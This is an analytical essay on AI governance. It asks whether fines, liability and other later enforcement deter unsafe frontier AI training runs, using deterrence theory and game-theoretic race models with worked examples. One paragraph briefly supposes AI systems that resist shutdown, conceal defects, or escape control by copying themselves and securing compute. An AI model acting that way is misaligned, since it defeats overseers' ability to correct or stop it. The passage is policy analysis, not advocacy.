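# Whether credible threats of future external enforcement deter unsafe AI development

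## What a threat of later enforcement is meant to do

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect a response that leaves it worse off than if it had refrained. Tax authorities and traffic police depend on it, as do states that want to keep other states from attacking. In AI governance, external enforcement is a response from outside the company that builds a system, such as a regulator's fine, a court order, the loss of access to a market or to chips, or, in the extreme case, sabotage by a rival state. Nobody has settled how the prospect of such a response affects a developer's conduct beforehand. It could make the developer more careful, have no effect, or make the developer hurry to finish before the response arrives.

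A developer might have to decide this month whether to start training a model that will probably be good at breaking into computer networks. Secure storage for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and reliable tests for dangerous abilities would take another year to build. If the company starts now, it expects to reach customers before its closest rival. If a regulator later concludes that the run was unsafe, the company will pay a fine in about three years, after an investigation, a decision and an appeal. The company is therefore weighing a near and fairly sure gain against a distant penalty that it will pay only if several things happen first.

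A training run is unsafe if it trains a powerful model without the safeguards that the model's likely capabilities call for, whether or not a law requires them. An enforcer has to decide what those safeguards are before it can threaten anyone, and that is hard. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment offers an answer, which is to use if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays until they are. His main example is a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help from it, and could store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Otherwise it would have to stop. Companies were adopting such commitments voluntarily when Karnofsky wrote, and he noted that regulators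 could enforce them too.

### What a threat needs in order to work

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a threat of harm can change someone's conduct only if that person sees the harm coming and can avoid it by complying. The second condition requires assurance, a promise that those who comply will escape the harm. If a developer expects the same fine whatever it does, the fine gives it no reason to pay for safeguards.

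Schelling also pointed out that a jail meant to confine people succeeds by holding many of them, while a jail meant to threaten people succeeds when it holds few. A regulator's record of never having fined an AI developer is therefore consistent with either an excellent deterrent or a worthless one.

A threat is credible when its target believes that the enforcer will be able and willing to carry it out when the time comes. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement, that behaviour depends on the perceived probability and size of a sanction rather than the actual ones. Hiring more inspectors may therefore not change behaviour for some time. Beliefs matter between governments too. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a slowdown under threat of sabotage depends on each side believing that its own project runs a substantial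 risk if it continues. Having the means to strike is not enough to create that belief. As Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a state must also persuade others of its intentions.

Enforcement lag is the time between an unsafe act and the moment the response takes effect. Investigation and litigation cause some of the lag, and legislators can add more. The EU, for example, imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks) from August 2025 but gave the European Commission power to fine them only from August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). During the lag, a developer has an incentive to act first, which is the extra gain from finishing before a rival does or before an enforcer can respond.

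A developer may also hope to escape enforcement, or escape it by accident, because the unsafe act succeeds so well or does so much damage that the enforcer can no longer respond. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Daniel Filan raised the extreme case with Weil, a legal scholar, that once an AI system has destroyed the world, it is too late to sue. Weil thought that the developer would die too and so has some reason for care, though far less than the loss of eight billion people would warrant. In a milder case, a government might come to depend so heavily on a company's systems that it could no longer shut them off without serious harm.

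The responses discussed so far are punishments, which impose a penalty after the act. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, gives the example of a parked car, where a camera, an anti-theft device or an empty back seat makes a thief look for an easier target. In Nakao's formal model (*Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, 2019), a defending state divides its resources between forces that make it more likely to repel an attack and forces that increase the attacker's losses. For an AI project, denial could mean control over the chips that a training run needs. Some measures both punish and deny. A ban from the European market punishes a developer that has already trained its model, and if a developer foresees the ban, the training run is worth less to begin with.

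### Developers, users and the systems themselves

A model can do harm because its developer was careless or because somebody misused it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines accident risks as those from unintended behaviour, for instance after operator error or a badly specified goal, and misuse risks as those from harm that the deployer or user intends. Deterrence has to reach different people in each case. Unsafe development is the work of a small number of companies that a regulator or court can at least find, and these companies have large revenues and employees who may talk. Misuse may be the work of a fraudster or a foreign intelligence service, whom the police first have to identify.

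Both can appear in one law. From 2 December 2026 the EU prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) sets out separate tests for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to produce such material, or if it lacks adequate safeguards against output that is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. A deployer breaks it only by using the system to make the material, and accidental generation does not count. The threat to the provider therefore concerns the system's safeguards, even though the harm comes from misuse.

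A threat of later enforcement has to reach the people who decide on a training run before they start it, because threatening the AI system itself may not work. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future, so a penalty would not deter them. Schelling noticed a similar problem in traffic, where a driver can bluff another driver out of an intersection but cannot bluff an unmanned vehicle. Developers could try to build such preferences in, but a system that wants to keep running might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers a system that already has such aims and has escaped human control. If it could copy itself and secure its own computing power, sanctions, liability and perhaps even force might lose their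 effect.

### The condition under which the developer goes ahead

The modern economics of enforcement starts from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Its assumption is that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. For an actor who is indifferent to risk and faces only a fine, Polinsky and Shavell reduce this to a comparison between the gain and the fine multiplied by its probability. Adding the delay, and separating the ways in which a response can fail, gives the condition for the developer above. It goes ahead when

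G > q · c · k · S / (1 + r)^T

G is the gain from starting now instead of waiting, q is the chance of detection, c is the chance that the enforcer acts once it has detected the run, and k is the chance that it is still able to act. S is the sanction, r is the yearly rate at which the developer discounts future money, and T is the enforcement lag in years.

In this hypothetical example, a firm with a turnover of $40bn faces a sanction of 3 percent of turnover, or $1.2bn. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that rate as the EU's ceiling on fines for model providers. Detection and action each have a probability of 0.5, the enforcer keeps its power to act (k = 1), the discount rate is 15 percent and the lag is three years. The three probabilities multiply to 0.25, which reduces the sanction to $0.3bn. Discounting over three years divides that by 1.52,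 giving an expected cost of about $0.2bn. If starting now is worth $0.5bn, the firm will start, because the gain exceeds the expected cost.

| Change to the example | Expected cost | Enough to outweigh a gain of $0.5bn? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.20bn | No |
| k falls to 0.5 | $0.10bn | No |
| The fine arrives at once (T = 0) | $0.30bn | No |
| q and c both rise to 0.8 | $0.505bn | Barely |
| The fine rises to $3.1bn | $0.51bn | Barely |

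Eliminating the lag would do surprisingly little if k stayed the same, because discounting removes only a third of the fine. A long lag weakens the threat mainly by lowering k. In three years, a company can move its assets, run out of money or become too important to punish. A company that expects the run to succeed spectacularly may also expect k to be low exactly when G is high.

### What a regulator can change

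Regulators can raise the chance of detection, q, by ordinary administrative means such as audits and informants, more easily than they can change the other terms. The EU has opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public and from companies that build on others' models, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai. The report also quotes a member of the European Parliament complaining that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Self-reporting costs even less. If a violator who stays silent expects to pay $0.2bn, the regulator can set the fine for those who confess slightly below that. Polinsky and Shavell show that violators then do better by confessing while deterrence hardly weakens, and early notice may let somebody contain the harm. *Frontier AI Auditing*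 describes safe harbours that work this way, with lower penalties for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations.

The enforcer's staff, budget and political backing largely determine c. Jurisdiction affects k. LawAI warns that victims may struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with few assets in their country.

Legislators can raise S on paper, but a firm can lose no more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that a party with $30,000 therefore treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as it treats one of $30,000. He also gives the example of a utility with $100m in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Lawfare applies the point to AI, using Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125bn of damage, to illustrate the scale of disaster that probably no AI firm could pay for alone.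 One proposal, on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make rival developers cover the excess together, each in proportion to its riskiness. That would increase the money available to pay the sanction and give every firm a financial interest in its competitors' caution.

Another way around the ceiling is to penalize the unsafe run itself instead of waiting for harm. Polinsky and Shavell compare a fine for keeping chemicals in a substandard tank with a fine for the spill. The first can be much smaller and deter equally well, because it only has to match the expected harm. For AI, this approach also lets the enforcer act before a catastrophe can put the developer out of reach. However, someone must estimate the expected harm of a training run, which is far harder than inspecting a tank.

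The choice between spending on catching more violators and spending on punishing them more harshly depends on the target's attitude to risk. In the condition above, doubling q and doubling S have the same effect. Becker showed that people who like risk respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity, and that the reverse holds for people who dislike risk. A founder willing to bet the company on being first may well like risk, though that is a guess about temperament.

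The threat also deters less when careful developers can't be sure of avoiding wrongful punishment. Suppose a careful developer still has a one-in-ten chance of the same $1.2bn fine three years later. Being careful then has an expected cost of about $0.08bn, so the extra cost of the unsafe run falls from $0.20bn to $0.12bn. A harsher fine would raise the expected cost of both careful and unsafe development.

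A regulator cannot change r, but it can reduce G through denial or by holding back a firm's rival. Suppose $0.35bn of the $0.5bn gain comes from beating the rival to market. If the same threat holds the rival back, that $0.35bn disappears, and the remaining $0.15bn is less than the expected cost. A fine can therefore deter firms in a race when it applies to all of them, even if it would not deter a firm that faced it alone.

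A threat of later enforcement can also encourage the runs it is meant to deter. Suppose the regulator announces that by next year it will have the staff to raise q and c to 0.8. A run worth $0.4bn is profitable today but would not be then. Unless the stronger enforcement also applies to runs already under way, the announcement gives the developer a reason to start this year.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different terms. Formal models can show when a penalty slows a race and when it speeds one up, but the modeller chooses the probabilities. Experiments and enforcement records from other industries measure how people respond to delay and to the odds of getting caught, mostly in settings where offenders cannot put themselves beyond the enforcer's reach. The conduct of AI developers is more direct evidence, but there are few cases, and a company that slows down may have had other reasons.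 The powers and past decisions of regulators and courts help to estimate c and T. The closest evidence on k comes from nuclear history, since some governments raced to finish a weapon before anyone could stop them. Proposals to inspect training runs and control chips would raise q and k if states agreed to them.

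## Models of an AI race in which unsafe developers can be punished

How much a developer gains by skipping safeguards depends on its rivals. Comparing one firm's gain with its expected penalty takes that gain as given, whereas formal models of a race derive it from the competition between developers. The modeller can then add a penalty and work out which developers would change their behaviour.

### A race in rounds

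*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race between two teams that must each complete W steps of development. A safe team completes one step per round and pays a cost c for its precautions. An unsafe team skips the precautions and completes s steps per round, where s is greater than 1, so it needs only W/s rounds. In every round the teams divide a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. The first team to complete all W steps wins a prize B, and teams that finish together split it.

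With probability p, an unsafe team loses everything it has earned to a disaster. It may also be found out in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round. In the main example, W is 100, B is 10,000, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5.

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best move. In a population of 100 teams, some always play safe, some never do, and some start safe and then repeat whatever their rival did in the previous round. Now and then a team compares its average earnings per round, f₁, with another team's, f₂, and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))), where β sets how strongly earnings influence imitation. This probability is one half if the two earn the same, and it approaches 1 as the other team's lead grows. Occasionally a team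 tries a strategy at random.

Teams in this model stop developing unsafely only after other teams have earned more by developing safely, and they never anticipate a sanction. The model therefore describes how past enforcement changes conduct, and is less informative about threats that nobody has yet carried out.

### Where unsafe play wins

When the race is short and the prize B is much larger than yearly business earnings, the outcome depends mostly on the speed advantage s of unsafe development and its disaster risk p. Two safe teams finish together after W rounds and each earn B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe teams finish sooner and each earn sB/(2W) per round, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both teams are therefore better off playing safe if p is greater than 1 − 1/s.

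Imitation can still lead teams to unsafe play, because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Safe play spreads more readily than unsafe play if it earns more against an even mix of the two. Over one meeting with each type of rival, a safe team earns a total of B/2W, all of it from the safe rival, while an unsafe team earns (1 − p) times 3sB/2W. Safe play therefore spreads more readily only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

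When s is 1.5, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the danger alone is enough to make teams play safe, and below 0.33, teams earn more if they all play unsafe. Between the two, every team would prefer that all play safe, but unsafe play still takes over. Han and colleagues see a case for regulating a short race only in this middle range.

The upper boundary of 0.78 depends on the questionable assumption that if a disaster ruins the unsafe winner, its safe rival does not collect the prize. If the rival did collect it, the same calculation would put the boundary at 0.54, and much of the middle range would need no regulator. Adding competitors raises the boundary, to 0.94 with five teams, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that cuts corners.

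Neither boundary depends on the chance that an unsafe team is found out. An unsafe team facing a safe one earns 2.4 per round from the market, so even if it were caught in all 67 rounds, it would lose about 160, compared with a prize of 10,000. Han and colleagues also tried a longer penalty, in which a team that is caught loses its revenue in later rounds too, but this did not change the result for short races. A comparable regulator would pull a company's current product from the market while the company kept training the next one.

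In a very long race, the prize is too remote to matter, so the revenue from each round determines which strategy spreads. Detection then has a large effect. With the same values for b, c and s and no detection, consistently safe play spreads only if the disaster risk exceeds 0.64. If unsafe teams are caught in half of all rounds, it spreads even when there is no risk of disaster. A regulator that can only interrupt current sales can therefore deter unsafe development only if developers care about those sales.

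### Sanctions that slow the offender

A sanction that reduces speed does better in a short race, because speed wins the prize. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a team that always plays safe and slows any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge with it. Punishing a rival also slows the punisher somewhat.

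Punishment can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the unsafe team. Suppose that each sanction reduces both teams' speeds by 1. The safe team then stops, while the unsafe team moves at 0.5 steps per round and still wins, but after 198 rounds instead of 67. Since teams compare earnings per round, taking three times as long to win the prize makes the unsafe strategy much less worth imitating. The disaster risk above which punishers displace unsafe teams falls from 0.78 to 0.60. This threshold is 1 − 1/(s + 2W/R), where R is the number of rounds that the punished race lasts. (The published formula has 2WR instead of 2W/R, which does not follow from the line before it.) If the sanction reduces both speeds by 1.5 or more, neither team ever finishes, and the threshold drops to 0.33, because punishers who meet each other still finish and share the prize, whereas an unsafe team that meets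 a punisher gets nothing.

The result depends on winning late being worth much less than winning early. A company that expects to dominate its market for decades may not mind waiting. Han and colleagues also find that punishers can lose ground to safe teams that never punish. These passive teams do just as well as punishers when no unsafe team is around, so they can multiply. Unsafe teams then return to exploit them, and punishers in turn replace the unsafe teams. An outside enforcer with its own budget would avoid this weakness.

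### A sanction that arrives late

In Han and colleagues' model, a sanction takes effect one round after the offence. Their speeds can also be used to work out the effect of a longer delay. Suppose the race is 90 steps long (W = 90), and a safe team takes one step per round while an unsafe team takes 1.5 (s = 1.5). The safe team then finishes in round 90 and the unsafe team in round 60. Suppose also that an outside enforcer cuts the unsafe team's speed to 0.5 and doesn't change the safe team's.

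| Sanction takes effect after round | Unsafe team finishes in round | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 | Safe team |
| 30 | 120 | Safe team |
| 45 | 90 | Tie |
| 50 | 80 | Unsafe team |
| 70 | 60 | Unsafe team |

The unsafe team wins in round 60, so a sanction that starts in round 70 has no effect. To prevent that win, the enforcer must act by round 45, because a later sanction only delays it. The deadline is W(1 − v)/(s − v), where W is the number of rounds the safe team needs to finish, and s and v are the unsafe team's speeds before and after the sanction, as multiples of the safe team's speed. If the unsafe team were twice as fast as the safe team, instead of 1.5 times as fast, the deadline would be round 30. The enforcer therefore has less time when developers gain more speed by cutting corners.

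If a round lasts two weeks, the unsafe team finishes after about two years and four months. A penalty with a three-year lag arrives in round 78, after the team has finished. It can then work only by taking away the prize, and the winner may be able to resist.

### Punishing everyone, or only those who pledged

A sanction that slows the unsafe team much more than the punisher creates the opposite problem. If punishing slows the safe team by 0.3 and the unsafe team by 1, their speeds fall to 0.7 and 0.5, and the punisher wins the race. Punishers can then take over even where the disaster risk is low and the teams would have earned more by all being unsafe. Han and colleagues describe this as over-regulation. They also tried rewards, in which a safe team speeds up other safe teams. Rewards did not cause over-regulation, but in the middle range they usually reduced unsafe play less than punishment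 did.

Whether this is over-regulation depends on whose welfare is counted. Social welfare is measured here as the average earnings of the racing teams, which leaves out customers and bystanders. With a disaster risk of 0.2, for instance, two unsafe teams together earn about 120 per round and two safe teams 100. Over the 67 rounds of an unsafe race, the advantage is about 1,300, and the race produces 0.4 disasters on average. If each disaster did outsiders harm worth a third of the prize, that harm would cancel the advantage. For AI systems that could help cause mass casualties, the region where unsafe play is "collectively preferred" may almost disappear once harm to outsiders is counted.

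A regulator would prefer to leave fast developers alone when the risk is low, but it may not know the risk in advance. Voluntary pledges are one way to address this. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which teams can commit to safe conduct before it starts. A commitment binds only if both teams make it. Only a team that breaks its commitment is punished, so teams that refuse to commit can act unsafely without penalty.

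At low risk, unsafe teams refuse to pledge safety, so nobody punishes them. In the lower part of the middle risk range, refusing is no longer an advantage, because teams willing to pledge play unsafe against any team that is not. A refuser then faces a rival as fast as itself instead of a slower one it could beat. Punishment applies only to teams that pledge and then cheat, and some of them survive if it is weak relative to its cost. The pattern is much the same when an institution punishes instead of the rival, although the model assumes that the institution always punishes and does so at no cost to itself.

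Much of the deterrence here comes from the safe teams' willingness to drop their own safeguards. That may be tolerable in a race for a better advertising tool. But if the danger falls on the public, a developer that drops its safeguards in response to an unsafe rival adds to that danger. If it would never do so, it loses the leverage that makes pledging attractive.

### Liability and the date of release

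In the evolutionary models, the sanction affects a developer's speed, but economists more often model financial penalties. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when a firm releases a system that may turn out to be unsafe. The firm can release it in the first of two periods and learn from experience whether it is safe, or spend that period testing it and release it in the second. A safe system brings the firm a profit of 1 and consumers a benefit of C. An unsafe one does harm D, of which the firm pays L in liability.

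For a firm without competitors, private and social incentives coincide if its liability L equals D/(1 + C), where D is the harm from an unsafe system. The firm receives only 1 out of a total benefit of 1 + C, so it should bear the same fraction of the harm. If C = 4, D = 50 and testing is perfect, the right liability is 10. Both the firm and society then prefer immediate release if the chance that the system is unsafe is below 9 percent, and waiting if it is higher. Making the firm pay the full 50 would lower its threshold to 2 percent and hold back systems worth releasing early. Because of the judgment-proof problem, a firm with only 4 to lose would release at any risk below 20 percent.

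Competition can lead firms to release too early even when liability is set correctly. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market afterwards, because it has gathered user data or customers find it hard to switch. Suppose that share is 70 percent, each system has an independent 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and both periods have equal weight. A firm that releases early alone has an expected loss of 0.1 in the first period. But there is a 0.81 probability that both systems prove safe, in which case the firm gets 70 percent of the market instead of 50. This gives it an expected gain of 0.16, which exceeds the loss. If the rival also releases early, the two firms share the first-period loss, so the incentive to release early is even stronger. Both therefore release early, and each ends up 0.05 worse off than if both had waited.

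A higher liability could restore the delay. In this example, a firm facing an early rival would hold back only if the liability exceeded about 12.2, instead of 10. The extra liability does no harm here because testing is perfect. With imperfect tests, it would also discourage some worthwhile releases in the second period.

Similarity between the systems makes the race worse. Being first matters most when both systems are safe, since an unsafe rival would leave the market anyway, and two systems built on the same methods are more likely to both be safe. Similarity can also lead to too little early release, because if testing is poor, each firm may wait for the other to try its system on the public first. Choi and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to judge the risk directly, as under the EU AI Act, because they have few ways to reduce first-mover advantages.

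In these models, firms always pay the liability in the same period as the harm, and they can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more. A system whose weights are circulating freely could not be withdrawn, so D would no longer be confined to one period. The liability needed to balance the incentives would then be larger, and the firm would be less likely to be able to pay it.

### More rivals and a danger they share

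In the models discussed so far, an unsafe developer mainly endangers itself or pays for the harm it does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) considers a catastrophe that destroys every lab's prospects, whichever lab causes it. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI models more capable. Devoting more improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of catastrophe for every lab.

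Such a danger can draw firms into a race in which each expects a loss. Suppose that two labs compete for a prize of 30, and that each lab in the race adds ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which both would lose 100. If both race, each expects 15 − 20 = −5. A lab that stays out while the other races expects −10, so it joins. An expected penalty above 5 would keep it out, but the other lab would then be sure of the prize and expect 30 − 10 = 20, so deterring it would take a penalty above 20. A penalty between 5 and 20 would therefore leave one lab still developing unsafely. Holding a rival back removes the incentive to race only if a developer that waits can still win the prize later.

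Adding labs generally makes the race more dangerous. In Gan's main calibration, two racing labs devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50 percent, and four devote 95 percent, the most the model allows. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a related conclusion in a 2026 working paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. According to Gan's summary, splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. However, Gan also finds that individual labs may slow down as their number grows if each new lab adds its full danger instead of taking a share of a fixed total, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

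In one model, three racing labs get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three to the pace that is best for them as a group would stretch this to 69 months and lower the chance to 6 percent. If only one lab kept to that pace, the others would slow down somewhat and the risk would fall to 57 percent. An enforcer that can reach only one of the three labs would therefore reduce the risk by roughly that smaller amount.

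Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, if every lab had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by moving faster.

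Gan's model has no sanction, but its equations indicate how large one would have to be. When all three labs keep to the common pace, a lab that breaks away gains about 2.75 percent of its expected payoff for each month it saves, nearly all of it from a better chance of winning the prize. The added danger lowers that payoff by only about 0.08 percent. An expected penalty would have to take away the difference, roughly 2.7 percent per month gained. For a lab with an expected payoff of $400bn, that is almost $11bn a month. The $1.2bn fine from the earlier example, even if certain and immediate, would offset the gain from little more than three days' lead.

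These sums depend on how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, which nobody has measured. Gan chose the value that makes racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In an alternative calibration with a 25 percent risk at full speed, the penalty needed falls to about 0.5 percent per month, or $2bn for the same lab. Han and colleagues also lacked data, so they chose their own values for disaster risk and speed. A regulator can use the models to see which quantities matter and in which direction, but not whether a given fine would stop today's developers.

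These models also don't show whether the threat of a fine is credible. Punishment is automatic or follows a fixed strategy, so no enforcer can decide that punishing isn't worthwhile and back down. The developers have few options too. Han's unsafe teams stay unsafe in every round, and Gan's labs pick one research share and keep it. Choi and colleagues' firms do choose a date, but they face the same liability in both periods. None of these developers can foresee a stricter regime and rush to finish before it starts. Studying that response requires a different kind of model, in which developers choose when to move.

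## Models in which an expected response makes developers hurry

In a preemption game, each player chooses when to move and gains by moving just before the other. Such a model can show whether expecting a response makes a developer act sooner. The developer might hurry to finish before a rule takes effect, to be first in line for a compulsory review, or to become so powerful that nobody can enforce anything against it.

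### Finishing before the rule applies

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn described a rush of this kind in *Public Policies Against Global Warming* (2008) and called it the green paradox. If the owners of oil and coal expect climate policy to become stricter, they may sell more now, so emissions rise in the short run. Suppose a government taxes oil at $10 a barrel this year and the interest rate is 5 percent. A tax of $10.50 next year equals $10 in today's money, so an owner saves no tax by selling now. But a tax of $20 next year equals $19.05 in today's money, so selling now saves $9.05 a barrel. An announced tax therefore speeds up sales if it grows faster than the interest rate.

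A developer can make the same comparison. In the earlier example, stronger enforcement next year raised the expected cost of an unsafe run from about $0.20bn to $0.505bn, or $0.44bn after a year's discounting. An unsafe run is then $0.24bn cheaper this year than next. That exceeds the $0.1bn a developer would gain by waiting for cheaper chips, so a developer that had planned to wait would now start this year.

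Unlike the oil owner, the developer can also avoid the penalty by building safeguards. If they cost $0.05bn, a careful run next year is cheaper than an unsafe run this year, so the developer has no reason to hurry. The developer rushes only if safeguards would cost more than about $0.30bn. Anything that makes compliance cheaper, such as free government testing, therefore also weakens the incentive to rush.

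The analogy with oil also fails because oil is a fixed stock. Selling a barrel today leaves one fewer to sell later, but a developer that rushes out one model can start on the next, perhaps with the first model's help. A rush in AI may therefore add dangerous training runs instead of only moving them forward. On the other hand, an exemption is worth less for a model than for a power station, because a model loses value quickly as competitors release better ones. A training run is also more dangerous if less safety research has preceded it, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whether it is emitted this year or next.

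Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers a way to estimate that extra danger. The deadline in the title means that a lab may reach each level of capability at most 12 months late, because a rival would need about that long to catch up. The lab in Gan's model obeys every rule, so it never rushes, but the equations can be used to estimate what would happen if it did.

The lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. As in Gan's model of racing labs, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The lab's total computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the amount used for capability research doubles the pace of development. Each month of safety research at the usual rate removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Half of the capability gain and three quarters of the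 danger come in the last three months.

Suppose the lab learns at the start that a licensing rule will take effect in month 15 and will exempt models that already exist. At its normal pace, the lab would be about halfway up the capability scale by then, so the rule would apply before most of the danger arose. If the lab instead moves all the computing power that serves its customers into capability research, raising research's share from 50 to 95 percent, it finishes in month 14.6. The chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 81 percent, mainly because the lab has three fewer months to learn about safety.

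Such a rush would be expensive because the lab would serve no customers for more than a year. If it kept some customers and raised the research share only to 75 percent, it would finish in month 15.8, too late for the exemption. Limited computing power may therefore prevent many rushes that one would predict from penalties alone.

A deadline can also change what developers expect of each other. Choi and colleagues find cases in which each of two firms does what it expects the other to do, so either both wait or both release early. They call early release by both a race driven by "fear of missing out". An announced deadline could start such a race even if neither firm cares much about the exemption itself, because the deadline gives each a reason to think the other will hurry.

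### Waiting periods

A regulator might require developers to wait between finishing a model and releasing it. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint labelled preliminary, argues that such a wait makes released models worse. It assumes that two firms each develop a model whose quality rises quickly at first and then more slowly, and that better models do less harm. The first firm to release takes a share α of the market, and the second gets the rest.

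In Qi's main example, quality after time t is 1 − e^(−t), firms discount future revenue at a rate of 0.1, and α is 0.7. A firm without a rival would release at t = 2.40, when quality is 0.91 and further improvement no longer makes up for the delay. A firm that has already lost the race would release at the same time, because it no longer has a rival to beat, and would earn 0.3 × e^(−0.24) × 0.91, or about 0.21.

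A firm that releases first at time t earns 0.7 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)), which reaches 0.21, the payoff from going second with a good product, at t = 0.38. Firms prefer to go second before that time, but after it each wants to release just before the other. Competition therefore pulls the first release forward to t = 0.38, when quality is only 0.32.

Qi then adds a waiting period during which the firm may not change its model, much as a drug company may not reformulate a drug under review. Qi concludes that firms would announce earlier by the full length of the wait. With a wait of 0.2, they would announce at 0.18, when quality is about 0.17, and the public would get a worse model at 0.38, the same release time as without the rule.

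This conclusion does not follow from the model. A wait of 0.2 delays a firm's revenue by 0.2 whether it goes first or second, so both payoffs shrink by 2 percent. The firms are therefore still indifferent between going first and second at 0.38, as the equation in Qi's appendix implies. The first firm would announce then, with quality still at 0.32, and release at 0.58. Announcing at 0.18 would earn it about 0.11, roughly half of what it could get by going second.

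Qi also has both firms release at time 0.38, which cannot be an equilibrium because they would split the market and earn 0.15 each, while either could earn 0.21 by waiting. In equilibrium, one firm releases at 0.38 and the other waits until 2.40, when its quality is much higher, at 0.91.

A waiting period can still lower quality if something outside the review fixes the release date. Suppose a foreign competitor that faces no review will release at t = 1. Without a review, a domestic firm would release just before then, with quality 0.63. If the review takes 0.2 and the firm can't change the model during it, the firm has to submit at t = 0.8, when quality is 0.55. Submitting then is still worthwhile for 70 percent of the market. If the firm may keep working on the model during the review, quality at release is 0.63 again, so the loss depends on safety work stopping during the review.

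Gan's equations suggest that the effect of a longer pause also depends heavily on how much the lab learns during it. If the lab pauses for the first 12 months, uses the freed computing power for safety research, and then develops at its original pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. If it gives all its computing power to customers and learns only by watching its existing models in use, the chance falls only to about 57 percent. If it learns nothing, the chance rises slightly, to 76 percent, because the existing model is in use for another year. The benefit depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured, so Gan fitted a value to a scenario.

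### Getting beyond the enforcer's reach

The condition for deterrence at the start included k, the chance that the enforcer is still able to act when the time comes. A developer that expects to outgrow the enforcer can lower k by hurrying. Suppose it will be out of reach after τ months, and that a response is equally likely to arrive in each month until then. If the enforcement lag averages T months, then

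k = 1 − e^(−τ/T)

If hurrying shortens τ from τ₁ to τ₂, the expected sanction falls by

q · c · S · (e^(−τ₂/T) − e^(−τ₁/T))

where q is the chance of detection, c the chance that the enforcer then acts, and S the sanction. The reward for hurrying is proportional to S, so a harsher sanction increases it. A longer lag increases it only up to a point. If the response is very fast, it arrives before even a hurried developer can escape. If it is very slow, the developer will probably escape at its normal pace.

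For example, suppose an unsafe project is worth $2bn more to a company than waiting, and the threatened response, a forced withdrawal of the company's products, would cost it $12bn. Detection and action each have a probability of 0.5. At its normal pace, the company would be beyond the reach of enforcement after 24 months. It can cut that to 12 months by spending another $0.3bn. Ignoring discounting, its expected profit from the project is as follows.

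| Average lag | Profit at normal pace | Profit if it hurries | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −$1.0bn | −$1.2bn | Does not start |
| 12 months | −$0.6bn | −$0.2bn | Does not start |
| 18 months | −$0.2bn | $0.2bn | Starts and hurries |
| 36 months | $0.5bn | $0.8bn | Starts and hurries |
| 10 years | $1.5bn | $1.4bn | Starts at its normal pace |

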